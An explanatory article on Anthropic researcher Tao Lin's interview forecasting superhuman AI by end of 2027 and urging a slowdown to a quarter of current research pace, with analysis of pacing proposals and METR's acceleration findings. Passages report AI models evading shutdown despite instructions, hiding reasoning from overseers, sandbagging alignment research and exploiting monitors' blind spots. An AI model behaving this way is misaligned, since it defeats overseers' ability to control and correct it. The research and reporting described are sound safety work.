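# Anthropic researcher Tao Lin's call for AI companies to slow down

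## Who Tao Lin is and what he said

Tao Lin is a safety researcher at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. In an interview that the nonprofit Palisade Research published on 15 November 2026, he said that AI companies should slow their research to about a quarter of its current pace. He also forecast that AI would match or beat the best human experts in almost every field by around the end of 2027, and that at some point after that nearly everyone would lose the ability to earn a living by working.

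Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is a frontier company, the usual term for a developer of the most capable AI models. The interview appeared four days before Anthropic's first day on the stock market. Lin gave the forecast as his own, not the company's.

### His work at Anthropic

Lin had been at Anthropic for about a year and a half, according to *All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable*, a 19 November article in the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal that gives one of the fullest accounts of the interview. That means he joined around the spring of 2025. *Anthropic研究员预测2027年底AI在几乎所有领域超越顶尖专家* (2026), written by the Chinese technology site IT Home and carried by the news portal 凤凰网, lists his title as "member of technical staff". AI companies use this title for engineers and researchers of very different seniority, so it doesn't indicate his rank. He is not the American novelist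 of the same name.

His earlier work was on automated alignment research and AI control. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. In automated alignment research, AI models do part of this work by proposing ideas and running experiments, and people check the results. The motive, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), is that AI models already help build their successors, so alignment may fall behind unless models can give alignment researchers the same kind of help. A harder problem, studied in the field of scalable oversight, is how people can align a system that is smarter than they are.

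A project from Anthropic's fellowship program illustrates this in practice, though Lin is not among its authors. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on ten kinds of failure in language models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). The agents had to devise the training methods and data, and improve scores on several public safety benchmarks at once without greatly reducing the model's general ability. Their best methods significantly reduced the targeted failures.

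Researchers in AI control assume that alignment may have failed and that a model might be working against them, and they ask how to limit the harm it could do. A common measure is a monitor, often a second model, that reads what the first one does and flags anything suspicious for a person to review. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists several recent projects of this sort. In one, from May 2026, researchers collected transcripts of AI behavior that exploits such monitors' blind spots. In another, from June, researchers tested defenses against a scheming model that spreads its sabotage thinly over many tasks, for instance by deliberately doing mediocre alignment research.

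Lin now works on safeguards, the systems that monitor requests to Claude and block harmful ones, including requests about weapons and hacking. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the company was recruiting analysts to stop its AI from helping anyone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Safeguards mainly address harm caused by users, but much of what Lin said in the interview concerns a different danger, AI systems that people can no longer control, which is closer to his previous work.

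### Palisade Research

Palisade Research is an American nonprofit that studies what advanced AI systems can do and how they might become dangerous. It is best known for experiments on whether AI models let people switch them off. In July 2025 it reported that some of OpenAI's reasoning models, when given a task to finish, sometimes got around a shutdown mechanism even though their instructions explicitly told them to allow shutdown. In February 2026 it repeated the demonstration with a robot. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made the behavior rarer in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

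Hacking is the group's other large subject. In September 2025 the group showed OpenAI's o3 model breaking into a simulated corporate network on its own, moving through three connected machines to reach the best-protected server and extract sensitive data. Two months later it described entering GPT-5 in elite security competitions. In one of them, the model finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human entrants. The group also ran a public contest for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals, which drew 295 submissions, nine of which won awards.

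Palisade is open about its position on AI risk. At the end of 2025 it ran a fundraiser titled "Help keep AI under human control", addressed to people who want to reduce catastrophic AI risks through research, science communication and policy. One funder promised to match donations up to $1.1 million. The interviews are part of Palisade's communication work, though the podcast listing of Palisade Research (2026) describes them simply as conversations with AI researchers about the latest research. In a January 2026 episode, executive director Jeffrey Ladish spoke for 85 minutes with Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, about models that learn to hide their reasoning from the people overseeing them. Palisade opened a new YouTube channel the next month. Lin was therefore talking to an organization that already shared his concern about losing control of AI, though that has no bearing on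 whether he is right.

### The interview and the share sale

Palisade posted the interview, a video about an hour long, on YouTube. The Serbian technology site Štreberi, in *Istraživač Anthropica* (2026), reports that it was published on 15 November, while 凤凰网 reports that Lin gave the interview that day. Both could be true. Clips were circulating on X by 17 November, and several press reports followed on the 19th.

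By then Anthropic was going public. *Anthropic Researcher Says Pretty Much All Humans Will Become "Permanently Unemployable"* (Wilkins, 2026), an article on the technology site Futurism, links to a Reuters report of 18 November that put the price at $83 a share. Trading began the next day. Wilkins noted that the offering was expected to be the largest in history. Anthropic pays its employees partly in equity, and Wilkins saw the warnings as a way to promote the shares.

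### What he said

Lin expected what he calls broadly superhuman AI to arrive in about 1.3 years, or roughly the end of 2027. Free Press Journal reports that he means AI that can at least equal the top human specialist in nearly any field, and that he gave programming, filmmaking and politics as examples.

Lin said people would first lose their current jobs and move briefly into other occupations, until AI could do those too. They would then depend on the state for money, with "no hope of ever finding employment again". This is what he means by being permanently unemployable, since AI and robots would do all the paid work and leave no other jobs to look for. He did not expect this to happen overnight, because companies would first have to build better robots than today's and then manufacture billions of them.

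He was less sure that AI would take over, by which he meant AI systems gaining control of the world against human wishes. A takeover need not kill anyone. Lin compared one possible outcome to the animated film *WALL-E*, in which machines meet every need of a passive human race. People in such a world might be alive, and in some sense content, but have no say over it. He did not think extinction particularly likely.

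Lin called for a slowdown, in which companies keep developing AI at a lower pace, rather than a pause, in which they stop some or all of the work for a time. He argued that competition pushes companies to release models quickly, which leaves too little time for safety testing. A slower pace, he said, would give researchers time to improve their safety practices and keep the systems under human control. Free Press Journal reports that he addressed AI companies in general, but does not specify whether he meant a unilateral slowdown by one company or a coordinated one among rivals.

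| Subject | What Lin said | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly superhuman AI | In about 1.3 years, roughly the end of 2027 | Free Press Journal, 凤凰网 |
| AI eventually removing humanity "from the equation" | Around 20% | Free Press Journal |
| AI takeover | Less than 50% | Wilkins, Free Press Journal |
| Nearly everyone becoming unemployable | "Very likely", with no date given | Wilkins |
| Mass unemployment as early as 2027 | Very unlikely, because robots will take time to spread | 凤凰网 |
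| Pace of AI research | Cut to about one quarter of the current rate | Free Press Journal |

### How his words reached the public

Most people who heard of the interview know it from a few sentences in an article or post. Wilkins's piece has the longest direct quotations, and other writers took them from there. Werdmuller's critical blog post, *AI will be able to defeat you, personally, very soon* (2026), credits Futurism for the quotations it responds to. Free Press Journal covers more of the conversation but paraphrases nearly all of it.

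The retellings differ most on when jobs will disappear. Wilkins writes that Lin expects humanity to become unemployable within "mere months", but the quotations that follow don't support this. In them, Lin uses "very soon" to describe when AI will become more capable than the person listening. Free Press Journal and 凤凰网 both report that he expected the change in employment to take longer, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns Almost All Humans Will Become 'Permanently Unemployable'* (2026) quotes him as saying that it could happen "eventually". The most likely explanation is that Wilkins conflated the date for superhuman AI with the date for the end of work, which Lin had kept separate.

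The date for superhuman AI has a smaller discrepancy. Counted from 15 November 2026, 1.3 years runs to early March 2028, a little past the end of 2027. *All humans will become unemployable* (Gupta, 2026) converts the figure to 15 months, which gives February 2028. Perhaps Lin was rounding, or he and Palisade recorded the conversation some weeks before its release, since 1.3 years before the end of 2027 is mid-September 2026. A gap of a couple of months is a noticeable fraction of a forecast this short.

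Some of Lin's terms were also overstated as the interview spread. *Anthropic researcher says AI could make nearly everyone unemployable* (Mark, 2026) reproduces two of the X posts of 17 November that spread it. According to one post, Lin predicts "general superintelligence" in 1.3 years. People generally use "superintelligence" for a system far beyond any human, whereas Lin's own definition requires only that AI be as good as the best expert. The word "permanently" is also used inconsistently. According to the other post, Lin predicts that nearly all humans will be "permanently unemployable", while Wilkins quotes the prediction once with "permanently" and once without it. This inconsistency matters little, because Lin's remark about never finding employment again makes the permanence clear enough.

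The proposal to slow down received the weakest coverage. Neither Wilkins nor 凤凰网 mentions it, so a reader of those two articles would think Lin had only made a prediction about jobs. Free Press Journal puts the proposal in its headline, but it paraphrases the figure of one quarter instead of quoting Lin and doesn't explain how anyone would measure the pace of research.

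## What cutting research to a quarter of its pace would mean

In its one sentence on Lin's proposal, Free Press Journal reports that research would continue at roughly a quarter of the "current rate". It doesn't specify what exactly companies should cut, how long they should keep to the slower pace, or whether "current" refers to the rate in November 2026 or to whatever the rate would otherwise have become. Depending on the reading, the slowdown would delay broadly superhuman AI by a few months or by several years.

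### What "pace" could refer to

"Pace" could mean research effort, measured by the hours researchers and their AI agents put in and the experiments they run. It could also mean the computing power companies use to train new models, how fast the models' capabilities improve, or how often companies release products.

A company's research, model releases, training compute and model capabilities don't have to slow down together. The Dutch blogger Vonk (2026) points out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that the models the public can use lag far behind those running in the labs. A company could therefore hold back releases while its internal models kept improving at full speed. It could also cut its research sharply and keep releasing models it had already finished. Even without increasing the computing power it used for training, it could make more capable models by finding better training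 methods.

Free Press Journal's wording supports the reading that Lin wants to cut research effort. His reasoning is less clear, because he complained that pressure to ship models leaves too little time to test them, which is a complaint about releases. Companies could address that by testing longer before each release, without slowing research. He probably goes further because he also worries about losing control of AI systems, which could happen inside the company that built a model, before its release.

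Even "the pace of research" could mean the work that goes in or the progress that comes out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that relates the two:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

Software progress here means better algorithms, data and methods, and labor includes work by AI agents. The exponents add up to 1, so a company that cuts both inputs to a quarter also cuts its progress to a quarter. If it cuts only labor, it keeps 0.25^0.55, or about 47%, of its pace. If it cuts only the computing power for experiments, it keeps about 54%. To reach a quarter of the pace through labor alone, it would have to cut labor to about 8% of the present level. Tadepalli offers the equation as one way to model research, and the exact exponents are uncertain,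 but a company that sent three quarters of its researchers home and let the rest use all its machines would still slow down by much less than three quarters.

Other advocates of a slower pace define it by the result. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define "pacing" as influencing when developers build AIs above a specified level of capability. That is closer to what worries Lin, but companies can't directly control when a capability arrives. They can only change what goes into research and observe the effect. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows what that means" when people call for pacing, and the same complaint applies to Lin's figure of one quarter.

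### Slowdown, pause, ban and halted release

Two weeks after the interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a small slowdown at the company. It had put off pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, called this a delay, while StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, called it a pause. Both words are defensible, because one training run stopped but the company's other research continued, so Anthropic as a whole only slowed down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects pausing AI development but wants to slow it down.

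OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). These pauses were short compared with what Lin has in mind. A company working at a quarter of its normal pace would lose as much work in about 15 days as OpenAI lost in the 11 days of the September pause, and nine months' worth over a full year.

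A ban makes some kind of AI illegal, usually with no date on which work may resume. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development, so it combines a ban with a pause. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). Lin's slowdown would not ban any kind of AI, so companies could still build broadly superhuman AI, only later.

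Halting a release changes what customers can use but may not affect research. Vonk mentions in passing that the US government pulled Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, around June 2026. By September he was writing his blog with help from Fable 5.1.

Lin's proposal also goes further than much of what people now call pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that did much to popularize the term, Amodei (2026) says that pacing doesn't mean halting technical progress. The AI safety commentator Daniel Eth, whom thezvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to one going 65 miles an hour. In that comparison, Lin's proposal would slow the car to about 16 miles an hour.

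### The effect on the date

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the interpretation. The dates are illustrative and assume that Lin's forecast of the end of 2027 is correct and that progress can be measured on a single scale.

Palisade published the interview on 15 November 2026, about 1.13 years before the end of 2027. If everything that drives AI progress slowed to a quarter of its pace, the same progress would take about 4.5 years, and broadly superhuman AI would arrive in mid-2031.

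But research is only one source of progress. AI models also improve because companies use more and better chips every year, and a cut in research effort wouldn't by itself stop that. The forum post *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* contains a guess that software accounted for about half of AI progress over five years, with computing power responsible for the rest. On that assumption, slowing only the software half gives an overall pace of

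0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625

The 1.13 years then become 1.8, which moves the date to about September 2028. The companies have cut their research just as deeply, but the delay is eight months instead of nearly three and a half years.

| What slows | Overall pace | Illustrative date |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | End of 2027 |
| Research labor falls to a quarter; research computing power and chip growth continue | 0.73 | May 2028 |
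| Software progress falls to a quarter; chip growth continues | 0.625 | September 2028 |
| Software progress stops completely; chip growth continues | 0.5 | February 2029 |
| All progress falls to a quarter | 0.25 | Mid-2031 |

The fourth row shows that if half of progress came from chips alone, companies could stop software research altogether and still reach the same point about 14 months late. This probably understates how much slowing research would delay progress, because larger training runs raise problems that researchers have to solve, so the two halves aren't really independent. The even split is also an old guess, and AI's growing role in research has probably raised the share that comes from software. If that share were three quarters, Lin's cut would move the date to June 2029.

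The word "current" also matters. If progress would otherwise have averaged twice today's pace until the end of 2027, companies working at a quarter of today's pace would need nine years, until late 2035, to make the same progress. If they instead worked at a quarter of whatever the pace would otherwise have been, they would still get there in mid-2031.

Cutting research to a quarter of its pace would quadruple any error in the forecast. If Lin is wrong by a year about when superhuman AI would arrive at full speed, the slowed date will be wrong by four years. His figure of 1.3 years, taken literally, is about two months longer than the time to the end of 2027. At a quarter of the pace, that gap grows to more than eight months, and the date moves to January 2032.

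### Choosing what to slow

In more detailed models than this one, the effect also depends heavily on what is cut. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, to estimate the effects of several measures. The median estimate was that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is probably this small because researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, so the delayed run starts with better ones.

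Waiting periods produced more delay for their length than the pretraining delay did. They bar a company that has developed a more capable model from using it to help build the next one until some time has passed. Lifland estimated that a 14-day wait, if kept up, would delay the arrival of AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by three and a half to five months. These waits interrupt the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, whereas the pretraining delay affected a single run. All the estimates have wide uncertainty.

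The closest thing to a detailed version of Lin's proposal may be a limit on the computing power used to make models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then shift much of the computing power away from capabilities research. In their example of a company without limits, this research takes 64% of the total. They also consider a 15% cap, which would cut it to slightly less than a quarter of that level. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development, by a year. That delay is substantial, but much shorter than the simplest reading of Lin's figure would imply.

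This kind of cap limits research to a share of a company's total computing power, and that total is growing. If a company cuts the share to a quarter and its total then quadruples, its researchers have as much computing power as they started with. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, by elifland and romeo (2026), favors combining a cap, which works immediately, with limits on which models companies may use for AI research, which have a more lasting effect.

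Another advantage of computing power is that outsiders can measure it, while no comparable measure exists for research effort. In the full version of the reallocation proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a database in which a company logs every task its chips perform, and argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even if the company tried to cheat. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even rules that don't mention computing power, such as waiting periods, would need such checks, since a company could otherwise break them on unmonitored chips.

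### Whether safety research would slow too

Lin's reasons for a slowdown imply an exemption for safety research, though Free Press Journal doesn't report one. He wants the slower pace to give researchers room to improve their safety practices, and they would have less room if safety research slowed by the same amount.

If all research ran at a quarter of its pace, companies would do 1.13 years' worth of safety research before reaching broadly superhuman AI, the same amount as without a slowdown, but spread over 4.5 years. Governments and outside evaluators would have more time, but safety research would not advance relative to capabilities. If safety research continued at full speed, companies would do four times as much of it as without a slowdown. If chip growth continued and the date moved only to September 2028, they would do 60% more.

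A slowdown could also free resources for safety work, though not automatically. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research falls from 64% of computing power to 19%. Most of the freed computing power goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%. The share for other research, which includes safety, rises from 4% to 11%.

If the amount of safety research is what matters, companies could increase it without slowing down. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modeled a lab that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. When the lab took the extra computing power for safety from its customers, and did so early, the probability of catastrophe fell from 25% to 14%, while the dates of new capabilities stayed the same. That probability was within one percentage point of the result under the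 best rule he tested that also cut capabilities research. This counts against the view that slowing research is essential, but Gan assumes that computing power spent on safety reliably produces knowledge that lowers the risk. If safety research mostly needs time, for example to see how models behave in use, more computing power won't substitute for slowing down.

An exemption would also need a boundary between safety and capabilities research, and companies would have a reason to classify as much work as possible as safety research. Dean and Larsen devote a supplement to where the line should go. Automated alignment research, Lin's former field, shows how hard it is to draw, because a method that makes AI agents better at studying alignment may make them better at AI research in general. This kind of safety research also depends on AI assistants, which would be weaker if capabilities progressed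 more slowly, so having four times as long might not produce four times as much safety research.

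## The forecast of superhuman AI by the end of 2027

Lin's call for a slowdown is urgent only if broadly superhuman AI is close. Lin thinks it is about a year away, in which case companies would have to start slowing down almost immediately. If it were twenty years away, they could keep working at full speed for a long time and slow down when researchers knew more about the systems they had to control.

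### What Lin's forecast means

凤凰网 dates the conversation to 15 November. Lin's figure of 1.3 years, counted from that date, runs about two months past the end of 2027, but he was probably rounding. The difference matters mostly when comparing his forecast with those of others who use the end of 2027 as a cutoff.

Free Press Journal doesn't give a probability for the date or explain how Lin arrived at it. The natural reading is that 1.3 years is his median, meaning he thinks superhuman AI is as likely to arrive before then as after. He may instead have meant the single most likely date, which usually comes before the median in such forecasts because AI could arrive much later than expected but only a little earlier.

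Matching the best human expert is much harder than matching the average worker, but Lin says "almost every field", which allows an unknown number of exceptions. Physical work is probably one, because he expects capable robots to take longer. His three examples, programming, filmmaking and politics, would require very different ways of judging whether AI had reached the standard.

Programming is the easiest to test, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. AI already writes a great deal of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But more code isn't necessarily better, and the best programmers also stand out for deciding what to build and for designing large systems that other people can maintain for years. A fair test might give an AI and a top engineer the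 same big project for a year and have other engineers judge the results blind. Few such tests could finish before the end of 2027.

Films have no correct answers to grade against, but a festival jury could compare a feature film made by an AI with the work of leading directors, without knowing the film's origin. The jury would need to see several films, because tastes differ and great directors sometimes make bad ones. It's also unclear whether generating a film frame by frame would count as filmmaking, since much of a director's skill lies in working with actors and a crew.

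Political skill is even harder to test. An AI can't run for office, so a test would have to be indirect, such as whether candidates who followed its advice won more often than those who hired the best human strategists. Elections are infrequent and luck plays a large part in them, so even if AI did match the best political experts at the end of 2027, showing it could take years. People may therefore still disagree about whether Lin was right well after that date.

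### METR's report on Anthropic

The most important public evidence for a date this early comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published ten days before the interview with Lin. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has tested the capabilities of AI models for years. Anthropic invited it to examine internal data and interview staff, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. They also report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

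Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and how much employees used AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025. METR found that growth had become 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), meaning Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

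Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. Adding models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to METR, this drop may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR settled on a pace of about twice the historical one and wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

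When unreleased models are included, the data don't fit a single jump in an otherwise unchanged rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see that pattern, with the jump at Anthropic's Mythos model.

For Lin's forecast, the cause of the acceleration matters as much as its size. If AI is speeding up the research, better models will speed it up further, whereas the gains from a one-time improvement in methods or management may run out. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, but thought that other factors had contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration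 over the next year.

Readers can't check these last conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will last. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the published part. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

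METR was fairly open about the weaknesses of the arrangement. Bot Mutiny reports that before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions.

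The findings concern well-specified tasks, and models increasingly score close to the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks. METR also reported that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". In October 2026, AI had therefore not matched the best experts even in the field where Anthropic uses it most intensively.

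As an employee, Lin may know some of what the company redacted. That would be a reason to give his forecast more weight than an outsider's, but people outside the company could not properly test it.

### From a faster pace to a date

At double the old pace, AI makes 2.6 years' worth of progress in 1.3 years. If the pace stays where METR put it, Lin's forecast therefore implies that AI would have needed about two and a half years at the old pace to match the best experts. That would fall to 1.7 years at METR's lower figure of 1.3 times the old pace, and rise to 3.9 years at 3 times. The pace of progress doesn't show how far AI actually has to go.

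An early date becomes much more plausible if the acceleration feeds on itself. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but neither took part in the assessment nor saw the unredacted version, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). A model's capabilities depend both on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently its algorithms use that power. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments and labor matter equally, the required speed-up in labor is the square of the speed-up in algorithms:

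(2 to 3)² = 4 to 9

Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra puts the speed-up needed today at around tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold. If AI's help with research keeps growing as models improve, what Cotra calls a "naive" extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Her calculation assumes METR is right that AI is the main cause.

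Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for this situation. The company meets it when AI has plausibly made progress twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. In a filing for its share sale, Anthropic disclosed that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

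Five days after METR's findings appeared, the AI Futures Project used them to forecast dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. This is close to Lin's definition, although they also describe the milestone as AI that can automate all white-collar work. They expected an earlier milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, in 2027. A company reaches this earlier milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, which is the right assumption for deciding whether one is necessary.

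They used several methods, most of which extend a recent trend until it reaches the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the growth in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
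| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

The dates in the table agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because the methods rely on much of the same information about Anthropic. The METR report was also the biggest single influence on the group's overall forecast. The simple extrapolations stop at an AI that excels at AI research. To predict when AI will beat experts in filmmaking or politics, the forecasters need their full model, which accounts for automation speeding up later progress.

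That model had just made a large error. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of the model. They kept the model and selected the runs that fit, while admitting that they had no firm explanation of what had gone wrong. This is reasonable when time is short, but the selected runs may be wrong in other ways.

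The group's record is mixed. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. By November, Lifland and Kokotajlo believed AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Because the group's forecasts changed this much within a year, they could easily change again, in either direction.

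The day after Lin's interview appeared, Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow down (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). Christiano previously led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, but he was speaking as a private citizen. He wants companies to halt algorithmic progress until they can protect their secrets. By superintelligence he means AI much better than humans at almost everything, which is more than Lin's definition requires, and his one-year window ends about six weeks before Lin's date. So his probability for Lin's milestone by the end of 2027 would presumably be higher, perhaps close to even.

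### The case against 2027

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings and then grew doubtful. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's evidence is only about AI research. People who expect superintelligence much later often accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but they doubt that it would then quickly excel in every other field, since developers might lack the data to train models in those fields. METR's report has no evidence on that question, so it shouldn't change the minds of people who already held this view.

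In Lin's examples, an AI working on algorithms can run an experiment and get a score within hours or days, but an AI learning to win elections might wait years for a result. A superhuman AI researcher might remove this problem by finding ways to learn from far less data. Nobody knows yet whether it could, and Lin's forecast of superhuman AI by the end of 2027 depends on the answer.

Tadepalli's second argument is that AI probably caused only part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. If experimental computing power had grown to twice its trend level, a figure used only for illustration, Greenblatt's model would predict 1.24 times the normal pace with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli considers it extremely likely that experimental computing power has grown faster than its trend, because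 a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. He expects this computing power to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI does. In that case, Anthropic could keep up the pace only by buying ever more computing power, and the feedback that makes 2027 plausible would be weaker.

Tadepalli also distrusts the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report. The twelvefold figure came from informal Slack polls that employees answered with emoji, and METR itself treated it as very loose evidence. Tadepalli tests a lower figure of seven. In Greenblatt's equation, working seven times as fast multiplies research output by 7^0.55, or about 2.9. If that speed-up were real, losing its AI models would reduce Anthropic's research output as much as losing 91% of its experimental computing power or, by a similar calculation, 98% of its researchers. Tadepalli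 doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either comparison.

OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was to give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to a labor speed-up of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 10 to 12% faster. The two companies' results aren't fully comparable, because the companies themselves differ and because OpenAI's researchers would still have had GPT-5.2, whereas Anthropic's may have been comparing their work with having no AI at all. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be a little larger than the OpenAI survey implies.

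Tadepalli also considers Google DeepMind, which he had stopped counting as a serious competitor, mostly because he believed that better internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. Then two new models, Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, did very well on benchmarks and closed much of the gap in public models. Yet DeepMind's results on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to the acceleration METR described at Anthropic. If AI's help with research were decisive, he argues, a company that got less of it should have fallen further behind. He concedes that the comparison is only indirect, because DeepMind probably still trails in internal models, the ones that speed up research.

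In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without people. The company said that reaching that point was "not inevitable" but might happen before most institutions are ready.

### How much of the disagreement comes from definitions

Forecasters also predict different milestones. The AI researcher Ege Erdil debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, about twelve years after Lin's date for superhuman AI.

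| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lin | At least as good as the best expert in almost every field | About 1.3 years, roughly the end of 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Much better than humans at almost everything | About one in three by mid-November 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | More competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Above 50% before 2029 |
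| Erdil | Same as Kokotajlo | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

If full automation includes physical work, as the phrase suggests, it is a harder milestone than Lin's, because Lin expects capable robots to take longer. If AI lagged behind in a single occupation, that could also delay full automation for years, while Lin's milestone could still be met because it includes the word "almost". The date of a forecast also matters. As recently as August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%, but by November he thought one likely in 2027.

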